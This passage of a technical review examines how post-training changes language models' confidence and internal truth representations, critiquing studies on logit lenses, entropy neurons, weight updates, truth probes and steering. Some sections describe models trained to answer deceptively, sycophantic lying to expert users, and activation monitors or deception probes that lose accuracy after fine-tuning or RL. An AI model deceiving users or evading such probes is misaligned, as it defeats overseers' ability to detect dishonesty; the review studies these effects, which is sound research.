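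The result of comparing a base model with a post-trained one depends on which model the lens is fitted to, just as it depends on whether a probe is frozen or refitted. A lens fitted to the post-trained model is trained to match that model's final output, so it can learn to reproduce at layer 10 some of the confidence that the network adds only at layer 30. Fitting the lens to the base model and applying it unchanged prevents this.

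Belrose and colleagues transferred a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it by SFT. They kept the matrices and vectors fitted to LLaMA but used Vicuna's unembedding. On conversations with assistants, the transferred lens matched Vicuna's output about as well as a lens fitted to Vicuna did. On general text, the fit was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. SFT had therefore largely preserved how the model turns intermediate states into output. They did not test a model trained with preference training or reinforcement learning, and they measured overall fit to the output, not confidence in answers.

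### A late jump in confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* applies the logit lens to the first token of answers from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, comparing each base model with its finished chat model. The comparison therefore covers all of post-training, not just reinforcement learning. The analysis includes only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95: 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each chat model, 500 right answers from each base model, and the few confident errors the base models made (97 from Mistral and 50 from Qwen).

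In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the margin stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 and then rose above 4 within three layers. *The Alignment Paradox* concludes that overconfidence emerges only in the last 15% of the network.

The way the researchers chose the answers guarantees a large margin in the final layer. A token with a probability of 0.95 has a logit at least 2.9 above that of its nearest rival. If the lens gives a margin near zero in the early layers, the margin of any confident answer must rise in some later layer, whichever model produced the answer. The paper says that the base model's 97 confident errors go through the same expansion, and that post-training makes such cases far more common. An appendix makes this less clear by calling the base models' margins "modest".

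The paper also records the layer from which the model's final top token stays ranked first. The table gives the average layer as a percentage of the network's depth.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The two Mistral models settle on their answers at almost the same depth, so post-training did not introduce late settling. The Qwen chat model settles three or four layers later than its base model, which is some evidence of a change near the output, but only in one of the two families.

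The rise in margin from the middle layers to the last ones isn't specific to errors either. Among the chat models' confident answers, the size of this rise separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62 in Mistral and 0.59 in Qwen. The rise seems to be how these networks ordinarily produce a confident token.

The small margins in early layers are also partly a product of the lens. In the same study, linear probes at layer 8 of Mistral distinguished correct confident answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.74, although the lens showed almost no preference between tokens at that depth. The hidden states clearly held relevant information that the unembedding could not yet decode. The lens formula in the appendix also omits the final normalisation. If the researchers omitted it from their measurements too, margins would have grown partly because the norm of hidden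 states tends to increase as layers add to them.

One result suggests an earlier change. At layer 16, the entropy of the lens's prediction was 2.72 standard deviations lower in the chat models than in the base models. The paper also reports that entropy stayed above 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) in all groups until the late layers, but the groups could still differ widely above that level, since an even spread over Mistral's 32,768 tokens has an entropy of 10.4 nats. The bias of the lens could distort this comparison too. If the difference is real, post-training had already altered the hidden states halfway through the network.

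A fairer test would give both models the same questions, keep all answers regardless of final confidence, and decode both with a tuned lens fitted to the base model. The layer where the models' margins separated would then be a much better guide to where post-training adds confidence.

### What a theorem about DPO proves

*The Alignment Paradox* also offers a theoretical reason to expect a late change. Write Δ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the amount by which it has raised that of the rejected answer. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope is

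∂L/∂Δ = −β σ(−βΔ).

This derivative is negative for every finite Δ, so gradient descent always pushes Δ higher. According to the theorem, a model that lacks the relevant fact lowers the loss "by scaling final unembedding logits", which sends the margin between its top two tokens to infinity and its entropy to zero.

The slope is correct, but it doesn't show which parameters change. Suppose the gap between two logits is the product of a weight w in the unembedding matrix and a value x in the final hidden state, with w = 1 and x = 2. Training can raise the gap from 2 to 4 by doubling either w or x. The slope of the gap is 2 with respect to w and 1 with respect to x, so gradient descent changes both, and the gradient for x propagates back through every earlier layer. The proof in the appendix calculates slopes with respect to the logits, which are outputs of the network, not parameters. It doesn't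 deal with individual layers, so the claim that the change happens in the unembedding is an assumption.

A higher Δ also does not necessarily mean that the model is more confident, because Δ compares two particular answers, while the margin compares the two most likely tokens. If both answers start with a probability of 1%, training can raise Δ by 9.2 by cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.0001%. The preferred answer can stay at 1%, and the other 98% or so can remain spread over other answers as widely as before.

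Δ also does not necessarily grow without limit. If people preferred one of the same two answers 70% of the time, and the training data included their disagreements, the average loss would be lowest at σ(βΔ) = 0.7, or βΔ ≈ 0.85. The theorem applies only if every comparison of a pair has the same result. This is often true in practice because datasets tend to include each pair only once. Even then, the loss quickly flattens as Δ grows, which weakens the push to increase Δ further. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the slope at Δ = 50 is about 75 times smaller than at Δ = 0.

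The experiments give stronger evidence than the theorem does that continuing to reward increases in Δ raises confidence. In the repeated DPO training of Mistral-7B, the average first-token margin rose from 3.61 after one pass to 4.51 after ten. The researchers also trained a version whose loss stopped rewarding increases in Δ beyond a ceiling, and its margin never exceeded 3.78. After eight passes, it made 35% fewer confident errors than the model trained with ordinary DPO. The experiment isolates preference training, but the researchers measured the margins at the output, so the results don't show where in the network the increase came from.

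### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are an obvious place to look for a change that works like adjusting the temperature. These last-layer neurons flatten the model's probabilities through the final normalisation.

Suppose that the part of the hidden state that determines the logits has length 6, and that entropy neurons add a part of length 8 at right angles to it, for a total length of 10. If normalisation scales the total to 1, the first part shrinks to 0.6. If the neurons add nothing, the first part has length 1 after normalisation, and every gap between logits is two thirds larger. With only two possible tokens, a gap of 2 becomes 3.3, and the probability of the more likely token rises from 0.88 to 0.97. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. Post-training could therefore make a model more confident just by making these neurons less active.

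Du and colleagues tested whether post-training had changed which neurons play this role. For each neuron in the last layer they took w, the vector that the neuron writes into the hidden state, and computed

LogitVar(w) = Var( W_U w / (‖W_U‖ ‖w‖) ),

where ‖W_U‖ stands for the lengths of the matrix's rows and the variance is over the vocabulary. A low value means that the neuron moves all the logits by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect after the softmax. They selected the quarter of neurons with the longest vectors, then took the ten with the lowest variance.

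Du and colleagues compared entropy neurons in five pairs of models across Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Two pairs consisted of a base model and an SFT model, and three of a base model and a finished chat model. In every pair, at least eight of the ten entropy neurons were the same. A measure combining each shared neuron's length and variance changed by less than 1% of its usual value in four pairs and by about 2% in the fifth. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

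This result rules out that post-training replaced these neurons with others or changed what they do. It doesn't show that the neurons are equally active in both models. Their activity depends on the hidden state that reaches the last layer, so a change in earlier layers could deactivate them without changing their output weights, as in the example above. To rule that out, a researcher would need to compare the neurons' activity in both models on the same prompts, or set the neurons in the chat model to their base-model values and check whether the extra confidence disappears.

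### Components that inflate stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) intervened on the components they studied, but they examined the confidence a model states rather than the probability of its answer. They used two finished chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

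Their internal measure of confidence is the average logit of six high ratings, such as 85 and 90, minus the average logit of six low ones. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation that replaced the model's answer with the correct one and left everything else unchanged. They focused on cases where the replacement sharply lowered the measure, meaning that the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

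Gradients gave an estimate of how much each connection between components contributed to the difference between the two conversations. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the highest-ranked components were almost all feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, which has 28 layers, the highest-ranked components were more scattered, and some were in the earliest layers.

Gradient estimates can give a high score to a component that only passes information along, so the researchers tested the components directly. They replaced one component's output with its output from the conversation that contained the correct answer, then measured how much the preference for high ratings fell. Several of Llama's early blocks had no effect. Llama's most influential component was an attention head in layer 14, halfway through the network, and Qwen's was the feed-forward block in layer 30. Removing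 the 3,000 top-ranked connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

Zhao and colleagues then subtracted a fixed fraction of the average difference between the two conversations from the outputs of the top ten components. They did this for every question, including those the model had answered correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the error fell less, by 57% for Llama and 33% for Qwen.

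Increasing the intervention on Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 of the difference lowered calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020, nearly the lowest of any setting, but raised the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome from 0.146 to 0.161. This suggests that the stronger intervention brought average confidence closer to accuracy but made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

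These experiments show that particular components in the middle and late layers inflate stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues also report that these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. This would be expected if stated confidence depended on a separate readout only loosely connected to any internal estimate. But the study does not include a base model, so the same components may already have inflated confidence before post-training. Zhao and colleagues name a comparison of base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints as a next step. The location is also less informative than it seems, because any component that selects the digits of a rating has to act after the network has processed the answer and before the last layer ends.

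### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Comparing a model's weights just before and after one stage of training isolates the effect of that stage, but most of the layer-by-layer work does not make this comparison. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, made it for public models trained with several methods, counting DPO as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT.

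Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, one trained with DPO and one with an RLVR-style method. Nearly every layer and every type of matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated near the output. The exception was the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. The researchers do not give a separate figure for the unembedding matrix.

How much training changes a model's weights seems to depend more on the data than on the algorithm. In a model trained with SFT on correct answers it had generated itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. In a model trained with DPO without earlier SFT on similar data, only about 7% did. Methods that train on text to which the model already assigns high probability make smaller changes, whether or not they use a reward.

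In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that RLVR rarely changed the unembedding in the 7-billion-parameter models they compared, while SFT changed it significantly. Most of RLVR's changes were in the layers between the input embedding and the unembedding, and were of similar size at every depth. If RLVR makes these models more confident, it probably does so mainly by changing the hidden states that reach the unembedding. With SFT, changes to the unembedding itself could also affect confidence. The study did not include DPO models, so its results do not directly test the assumption in the DPO theorem.

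These counts depend on how precisely the computer stores each weight. Public models usually use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that over 99.4% of weights changed in the training program's full-precision copy, in five reinforcement learning settings with a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning therefore changes nearly every weight slightly, but rounding removes most of these changes.

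In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, which changed most of the weights that had appeared unchanged. They also found that separate training runs from the same starting model make visible changes in similar places more often than chance would predict, so rounding is only part of the explanation.

Rounding matters less for explaining a released model's confidence, because if the model runs on the rounded weights, a change lost in rounding can't affect its output. But rounding does affect how to interpret the normalisation weights. These are often much larger than other weights, so small changes to them are more likely to be lost in rounding. They may look unchanged even if their training updates were as large as those for other weights.

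The way Wu and colleagues count unchanged weights is a more serious problem for their result about the unembedding. They treat a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed cutoff is unreliable, because the smallest change that bfloat16 can store depends on the size of the weight. In the reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, 77% of the weights count as unchanged under the fixed cutoff, but only 54% do under their own method. The unembedding may therefore have changed more than Wu and colleagues report.

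The number of changed weights is a poor guide to their effect on confidence. A researcher could test the unembedding by putting the base model's matrix into the post-trained model and measuring how much of the extra confidence remains, but none of these studies did so. Even a clear result would leave the rest of the network unexplained, because a small change to an early layer can alter what every later layer computes, and the effect on confidence may become visible only at the end of the network.

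## Probes for whether a statement is true

Chat models seem to separate simple true statements from false ones in much the same way as the base models they came from. Du and colleagues found that a probe fitted on a base model worked about as well on post-trained models as probes fitted on those models directly. Every statement in the test was either true or false, so the result doesn't show that graded uncertainty survives post-training.

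### The difference-in-means probe

To build this kind of probe, a researcher runs a model on statements whose truth is known and records the hidden state at one layer, at the last token. The truth direction is the average hidden state for the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements).

Du and colleagues, who take the method from Marks and Tegmark, then classify a new statement with

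p = σ(h · t),

where h · t multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The probe classifies the statement as true if p is above 0.5.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and average (1, 3) for true statements and (−1, 3) for false ones. The direction t is (2, 0), so the second entry has no effect on the score. A statement with the hidden state (0.5, 7) scores 1, which σ converts to 0.73.

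This formula has no offset, so the probe can misclassify statements when a researcher applies it to another model. If training adds 2 to the first entry of every hidden state, the averages become (3, 3) and (1, 3). The direction is still (2, 0) and the two groups are as far apart as before, but the average false statement now scores 2, so the probe classifies it as true. Subtracting each model's average hidden state before applying the probe would fix this, but it would also hide the shift, which is one form that internal overconfidence could take.

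The probabilities from this probe are not calibrated either. The average gap in score between true and false statements is t · t, which is 4 in the example. This gap depends on how far apart the hidden states are, and the method does not adjust it to match how often statements with a given score are true.

A probe might find a direction in any set of vectors, so *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with its weights replaced by random ones. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the pretrained weights. Pretraining therefore supplies the information the probes use, but this test doesn't show that the information concerns truth in general.

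### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe, trained on the base model and applied unchanged after post-training, tests whether the base model's way of encoding truth still works. A probe refitted to the post-trained model tests only whether the information is still available. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, training has probably moved the information to another direction, though the refitted probe may instead have found a different feature that happens to match the labels. If both fail, the information is either gone or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

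Frozen probes often become less accurate after modest training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two chat models to detect features such as harmful requests and private information, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. In 43% of cases, the frozen probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still present but encoded differently. Duan also tested running the models at lower numerical precision, which was mostly harmless. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes for private information and 8% for probes related to refusal. Duan did not test truth probes or reinforcement learning, but the results show that a frozen probe can't be assumed to keep working when a model changes.

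### Truth directions in base and chat models

Du and colleagues compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B, a version that had only SFT, and Meta's finished Instruct model. They used six sets of statements, about which countries cities are in, Spanish vocabulary, inventors' home countries, animal classes, chemical symbols and general science. For each test, they fitted the probe on five sets and measured its accuracy on the sixth. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

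| Test set | Base probe on base | Base probe on SFT | SFT model's own probe | Base probe on Instruct | Instruct model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
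| Science facts | 77.1 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 82.5 |

On the Instruct model, the frozen base probe was on average 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the model's own probe. It compared worst on animal classes, where it was 2.3 points less accurate, or about four of the 164 statements in that set. The frozen probe can beat the model's own probe because neither was fitted on the kind of statement used in the test.

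The result held in Mistral-7B. The base probe was at most 0.2 points less accurate than the Instruct model's own probe, and on Spanish words it was 4.7 points more accurate. Du and colleagues left out the SFT version of Mistral because its results on these statements were no better than guessing.

On cities, the same probe, trained on the base model, scored 81.1% on the base model and 95.9% on Instruct. The natural explanation is that the direction persisted and post-training moved true and false statements further apart along it, though a uniform shift in the hidden states could produce the same rise without separating them further, because accuracy also depends on the probe's offset. AUROC, which uniform shifts don't affect, would distinguish the two explanations. The large rise was also limited to cities in Llama. Accuracy on inventors and animal classes fell slightly in Llama, and accuracy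 on cities rose by only 2 points in Mistral.

Even a real increase in separation would not necessarily mean a stronger representation of truth. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that SFT on wrong answers raised the AUROC of probes for honest and dishonest conditions by 0.16 to 0.28 in five models. The paper cautions that the probes may be detecting other traces of the fine-tuning.

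### How similar are the directions themselves?

Du and colleagues also compared the truth directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The base, SFT and Instruct directions were all highly similar.

An earlier, informal experiment, *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, made the same kind of comparison for behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking. Each vector was the average hidden state for answers that showed a behaviour minus the average for answers that did not. The similarity between the base and chat models' vectors started near 1 and fell over the early layers, then for some behaviours rose back to about 0.9 around layer 11. A comparison at one layer can therefore misrepresent the whole network. Du and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama and layer 13 for Mistral.

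Cosine similarity is also a weak guide to whether two probes behave alike. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well the similarity between two probes predicts the AUROC of one on the other's data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation. A version that gives more weight to the directions in which hidden states actually vary explained 98%:

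cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data.

For example, suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. But the second entry hardly varies, so the probes rank statements almost identically, and their similarity weighted by these variances is 0.998. The frozen probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the truth direction is still there after training than the cosine similarity is.

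### Knowledge and refusal

To find where the models store facts, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from the true statement, and recorded log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)]. They repeated this for every layer and token position to map where a replacement makes the model more likely to answer TRUE.

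The important positions were the subject, the object and the last token. The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements, in both Llama and Mistral. The SFT models gave similar results, except for Mistral's on negated statements about Spanish words. That model tended to answer TRUE even to false statements, such as "The Spanish word 'bosque' does not mean 'forest'", which made its map for that set meaningless. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. The correlations therefore show that the main storage locations stayed the same, but they can't rule out weaker changes elsewhere.

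The same location can still hold information in a new form, which would explain why hidden states from the post-trained models often did not work in the base model. A frozen truth probe would not detect such additions because it measures only the old direction.

Refusal gave a very different result, which shows that these methods can detect a change. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. They then added refusal directions to the models' hidden states during harmless requests. The Instruct model refused all of these requests when its own direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's direction was added. The base direction did have an effect in the base model itself, which refused 59% of the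 harmless requests.

The low cosine similarity may partly reflect how the researchers chose the directions. For each model they used the token position that worked best, which was fourth from the end for the Llama base model and last for Instruct. The steering result is harder to dismiss. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern, with the base direction producing refusals on 9% of harmless requests and the chat model's own direction on 75%.

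### Why accuracy says little about uncertainty

A model could become much more confident internally without changing the accuracy of a frozen truth probe. If the probe scores every true statement 2 and every false one −2, its accuracy is 100% and its probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If post-training doubles the scores, accuracy stays at 100%, but the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02. By the test Du and colleagues used, the truth direction would count as preserved whether or not the scores doubled.

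Testing for internal overconfidence would require statements that the base model is unsure about, such as claims about where obscure towns are. A researcher could calibrate the probe on the base model, apply it unchanged to the post-trained model, and check whether the probe's probabilities still matched how often the statements were true.

Even then, a score near 0.5 would be hard to interpret. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out that it could mean either the model is uncertain or the probe can't distinguish the statements. They also object that probes with only two labels have to treat every statement as more or less true, even statements the model knows nothing about. They tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their three-way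 probes found a signal for the invented statements that was distinct from the signals for true and false statements.

If models represent a lack of information about a statement separately from whether it is true, that representation matters at least as much for calibration as the statement's position between true and false. Post-training could weaken this representation without changing the truth direction. The model would then still separate the facts it knows from clear falsehoods, but might be overconfident about everything else.

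### A belief or the coming answer?

When a model is about to answer TRUE or FALSE, its hidden state must contain information about which word comes next. On easy statements the model's answer is nearly always correct, so the labels "this statement is true" and "the next word is TRUE" nearly always agree. A probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones may therefore be detecting either the truth of the statement or the word the model is about to produce.

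This objection is much weaker for Du and colleagues if their appendix, rather than their main text, correctly describes how they computed the truth direction. According to the main text, they used prompts with four worked examples, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". According to the appendix, they used bare statements for this step and added the examples only for steering. Bare statements would not prompt the model to produce the word TRUE or FALSE next.

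*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to distinguish between the two possibilities. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model will output.

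On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe fitted only on these trials could be tracking either, and the labels give no way to tell. On rival trials the two are opposites, so for the same probe

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model answered falsely on every rival trial. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rival trials, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC for the truth of 1.000, so the true bit was still available. The same reversal appeared in models that had only been told to deceive rivals, so reinforcement learning is not its only cause.

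This result affects how to interpret reports that truth or deception probes stop working after reinforcement learning. Jayabahu cites Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after RLVR. A figure below 0.5 doesn't by itself establish that the model no longer represents what is true. Jayabahu's game doesn't establish that a belief survives either, because the prompt states the bit outright and the successful probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt.

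The game also shows that a large difference between refitted probes can come from the fitting and not from the model. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on ally trials. But a frozen probe can also fail where a refitted one succeeds. When Jayabahu moved one to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC was 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both makes it easier to tell which problem is present.

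### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which a probe alone can't show. If adding the truth direction to the hidden state changes the model's answer, later layers must respond to that direction.

Du and colleagues added the direction t to make models label false statements as true, and subtracted it to make them label true statements as false. They measured the effect as the change in the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), divided by the largest change possible. For example, if the average for false statements starts at −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.6, the effect is 1.4 out of a possible 1.8, or 0.78. On the cities set, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90 on the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88. Across the six sets, the base direction's effect was never more than 0.03 below that of the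 Instruct model's own direction. In Mistral, it was always at least as large.

These results are good evidence that the post-trained models still use the old direction, at least when they judge simple statements. They don't show what the direction represents, because making the model more inclined to produce the word TRUE would have the same effect as making it believe the statement.

The push was also very strong. Adding t once moves the average false statement to the position of the average true one. In Llama, Du and colleagues intervened at layers 8 to 12, and because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, the pushes could accumulate to several times that distance. An intervention strong enough to almost completely flip the answer reveals little about how the model treats intermediate values.

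Adding small multiples of t would be more informative about confidence. If adding a tenth of t raised the log-odds of TRUE by 0.4 in the base model and by 1.0 in the post-trained model, training would have made the log-odds 2.5 times as sensitive to the same internal signal.

A direction that can be used to read whether a statement is true does not necessarily steer the model toward true answers. Ying and colleagues extracted one general truth direction and 14 specific to particular kinds of statement, then added them to a Llama 8B model's activations as it processed factual questions. The specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The specific directions helped most where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and did almost nothing where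 it favoured the wrong one, so they mainly strengthened existing confidence and did not correct mistakes.

### Harder statements and social pressure

The six sets of statements used by Du and colleagues cover only a few of the ways a statement can be true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested a wider range in four chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that model's early layers, probes fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost all negated statements. Probes from the middle layers onwards did much better. At layer 12, which Du and colleagues used, a direction that reverses with negation still explained as much of the difference between true and false statements as one that doesn't. None of the six sets consisted of negated statements, so the direction shared by the base and chat models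 may partly be one that works only for positive statements.

Probes were also less accurate when the model had to combine several steps. On statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, a probe fitted on the same kind of statement had an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57. Probes did poorly on arithmetic with two or three operations as well. Reasoning models mostly face multi-step problems, so we can infer little about how they represent the truth of a calculation from the finding that a direction for simple facts survives.

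The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared directions fitted on bare statements with directions fitted after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in the chat model. Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences, but the bare-statement probes also lost accuracy at some layers when the question was present. Base and chat models therefore need to be compared on identical prompts, because an effect of the prompt could otherwise look like an effect of training.

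Ying and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models on a harder case, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. They first asked science and mathematics questions without context, then repeated each question with a biography presenting the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie.

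Within each model, they fitted probes on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, and tested whether the probes could detect the sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same pattern. Post-training had therefore changed how the hidden states for sycophantic answers relate to those for ordinary truths. However, probes trained on all kinds of truth together still worked well in a chat model.

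Their explanation is that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. But a model that changes its answer after an expert disagrees isn't necessarily lying. If post-training made the model give more weight to what expert users say, its internal estimate could have moved toward the user's answer, and a factual truth probe would then be less likely to mark that answer as false. Both explanations involve a change inside the model, not just in its output probabilities.

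### Which training stage changes the directions

The SFT model that Du and colleagues tested comes from the Tulu 3 project, not from an intermediate stage of Meta's Instruct model. Comparing it with the base model isolates the effect of Tulu 3's SFT. Differences between it and Instruct could come from DPO, reinforcement learning, or the different SFT each model had.

None of these studies tracks a truth direction through SFT, DPO and RLVR in a single model, but similar work on other concepts suggests that SFT causes most of the change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used public Olmo checkpoints to track a direction related to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model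 and 0.83 in the 32B model.

OLMo-2-7B shows a similar pattern across its training stages on Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall task. The model made 194 errors in 400 trials before post-training, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then levelled off.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, made a more controlled comparison by training the same four chat models further on mathematics or programming, with either SFT or RLVR. For seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, they measured the distance between the average hidden states for positive and negative examples. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, while RLVR largely preserved it. Truth was not among the seven, and training could change the direction from one average to the other without changing the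 distance between them. The starting models had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding RLVR to a chat model.

Reinforcement learning may change more when no SFT comes before it. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning that started from the base model. On the recall task, the frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as the refitted one. In another analysis of the same training run, the refitted probe showed no clear trend. Much of the frozen probe's loss could therefore come from information that moved to a different direction.

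## Probes for whether the model's own answer will be correct

Hidden states contain information about whether a model's own answer will be right, often more than its stated confidence does. No sound experiment has shown that reinforcement learning removes this information, and one small experiment suggests that it can add more. Comparing models before and after training is difficult because training also changes which questions they answer correctly.

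### A target that moves with training

The labels for a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly depend on the model, and reinforcement learning is meant to change them. The labels for a truth probe, such as whether Paris is in France, are the same before and after training.

Suppose a model's hidden state records the difficulty of each problem on a scale from 1 to 10. Before training, the model solves every problem up to level 5 and fails the rest. A probe that detects difficulty predicts success perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. After training, the model solves 90% of the problems at every level and fails the rest at random. The hidden state records difficulty exactly as before, but the probe's AUROC drops to 0.5 because difficulty no longer affects success.

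Accuracy would give the opposite impression. A probe with no information that always predicts the more common outcome would be right 50% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, so it would seem to improve. Probe accuracies should therefore be compared with this majority-class baseline. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, but it can still fall when the target changes, as in the example.

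One control for a changed target is to keep the labels fixed, for instance by using both models' hidden states to predict which problems the original model solved. Another is a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the wording of the question or response but no hidden states. If the baseline's AUROC falls as much as the probe's, the outcome has probably become harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the hidden states.

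In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found a large fall in AUROC without training the model. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with three settings for reasoning effort. Their probes used hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether the model's most common answer in five attempts at a mathematics problem would be correct. The text-only baselines used either the question's words, weighted by how distinctive they are, or only its length. The last four columns give AUROC.

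| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Question's words | Question's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The model's weights are the same in every row, so they cannot explain why the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The word-based baseline fell by 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the linear probe, which suggests that most of the fall came from a target that was harder to predict from the question. The same fall after reinforcement learning could easily be mistaken for evidence that training had damaged the signal.

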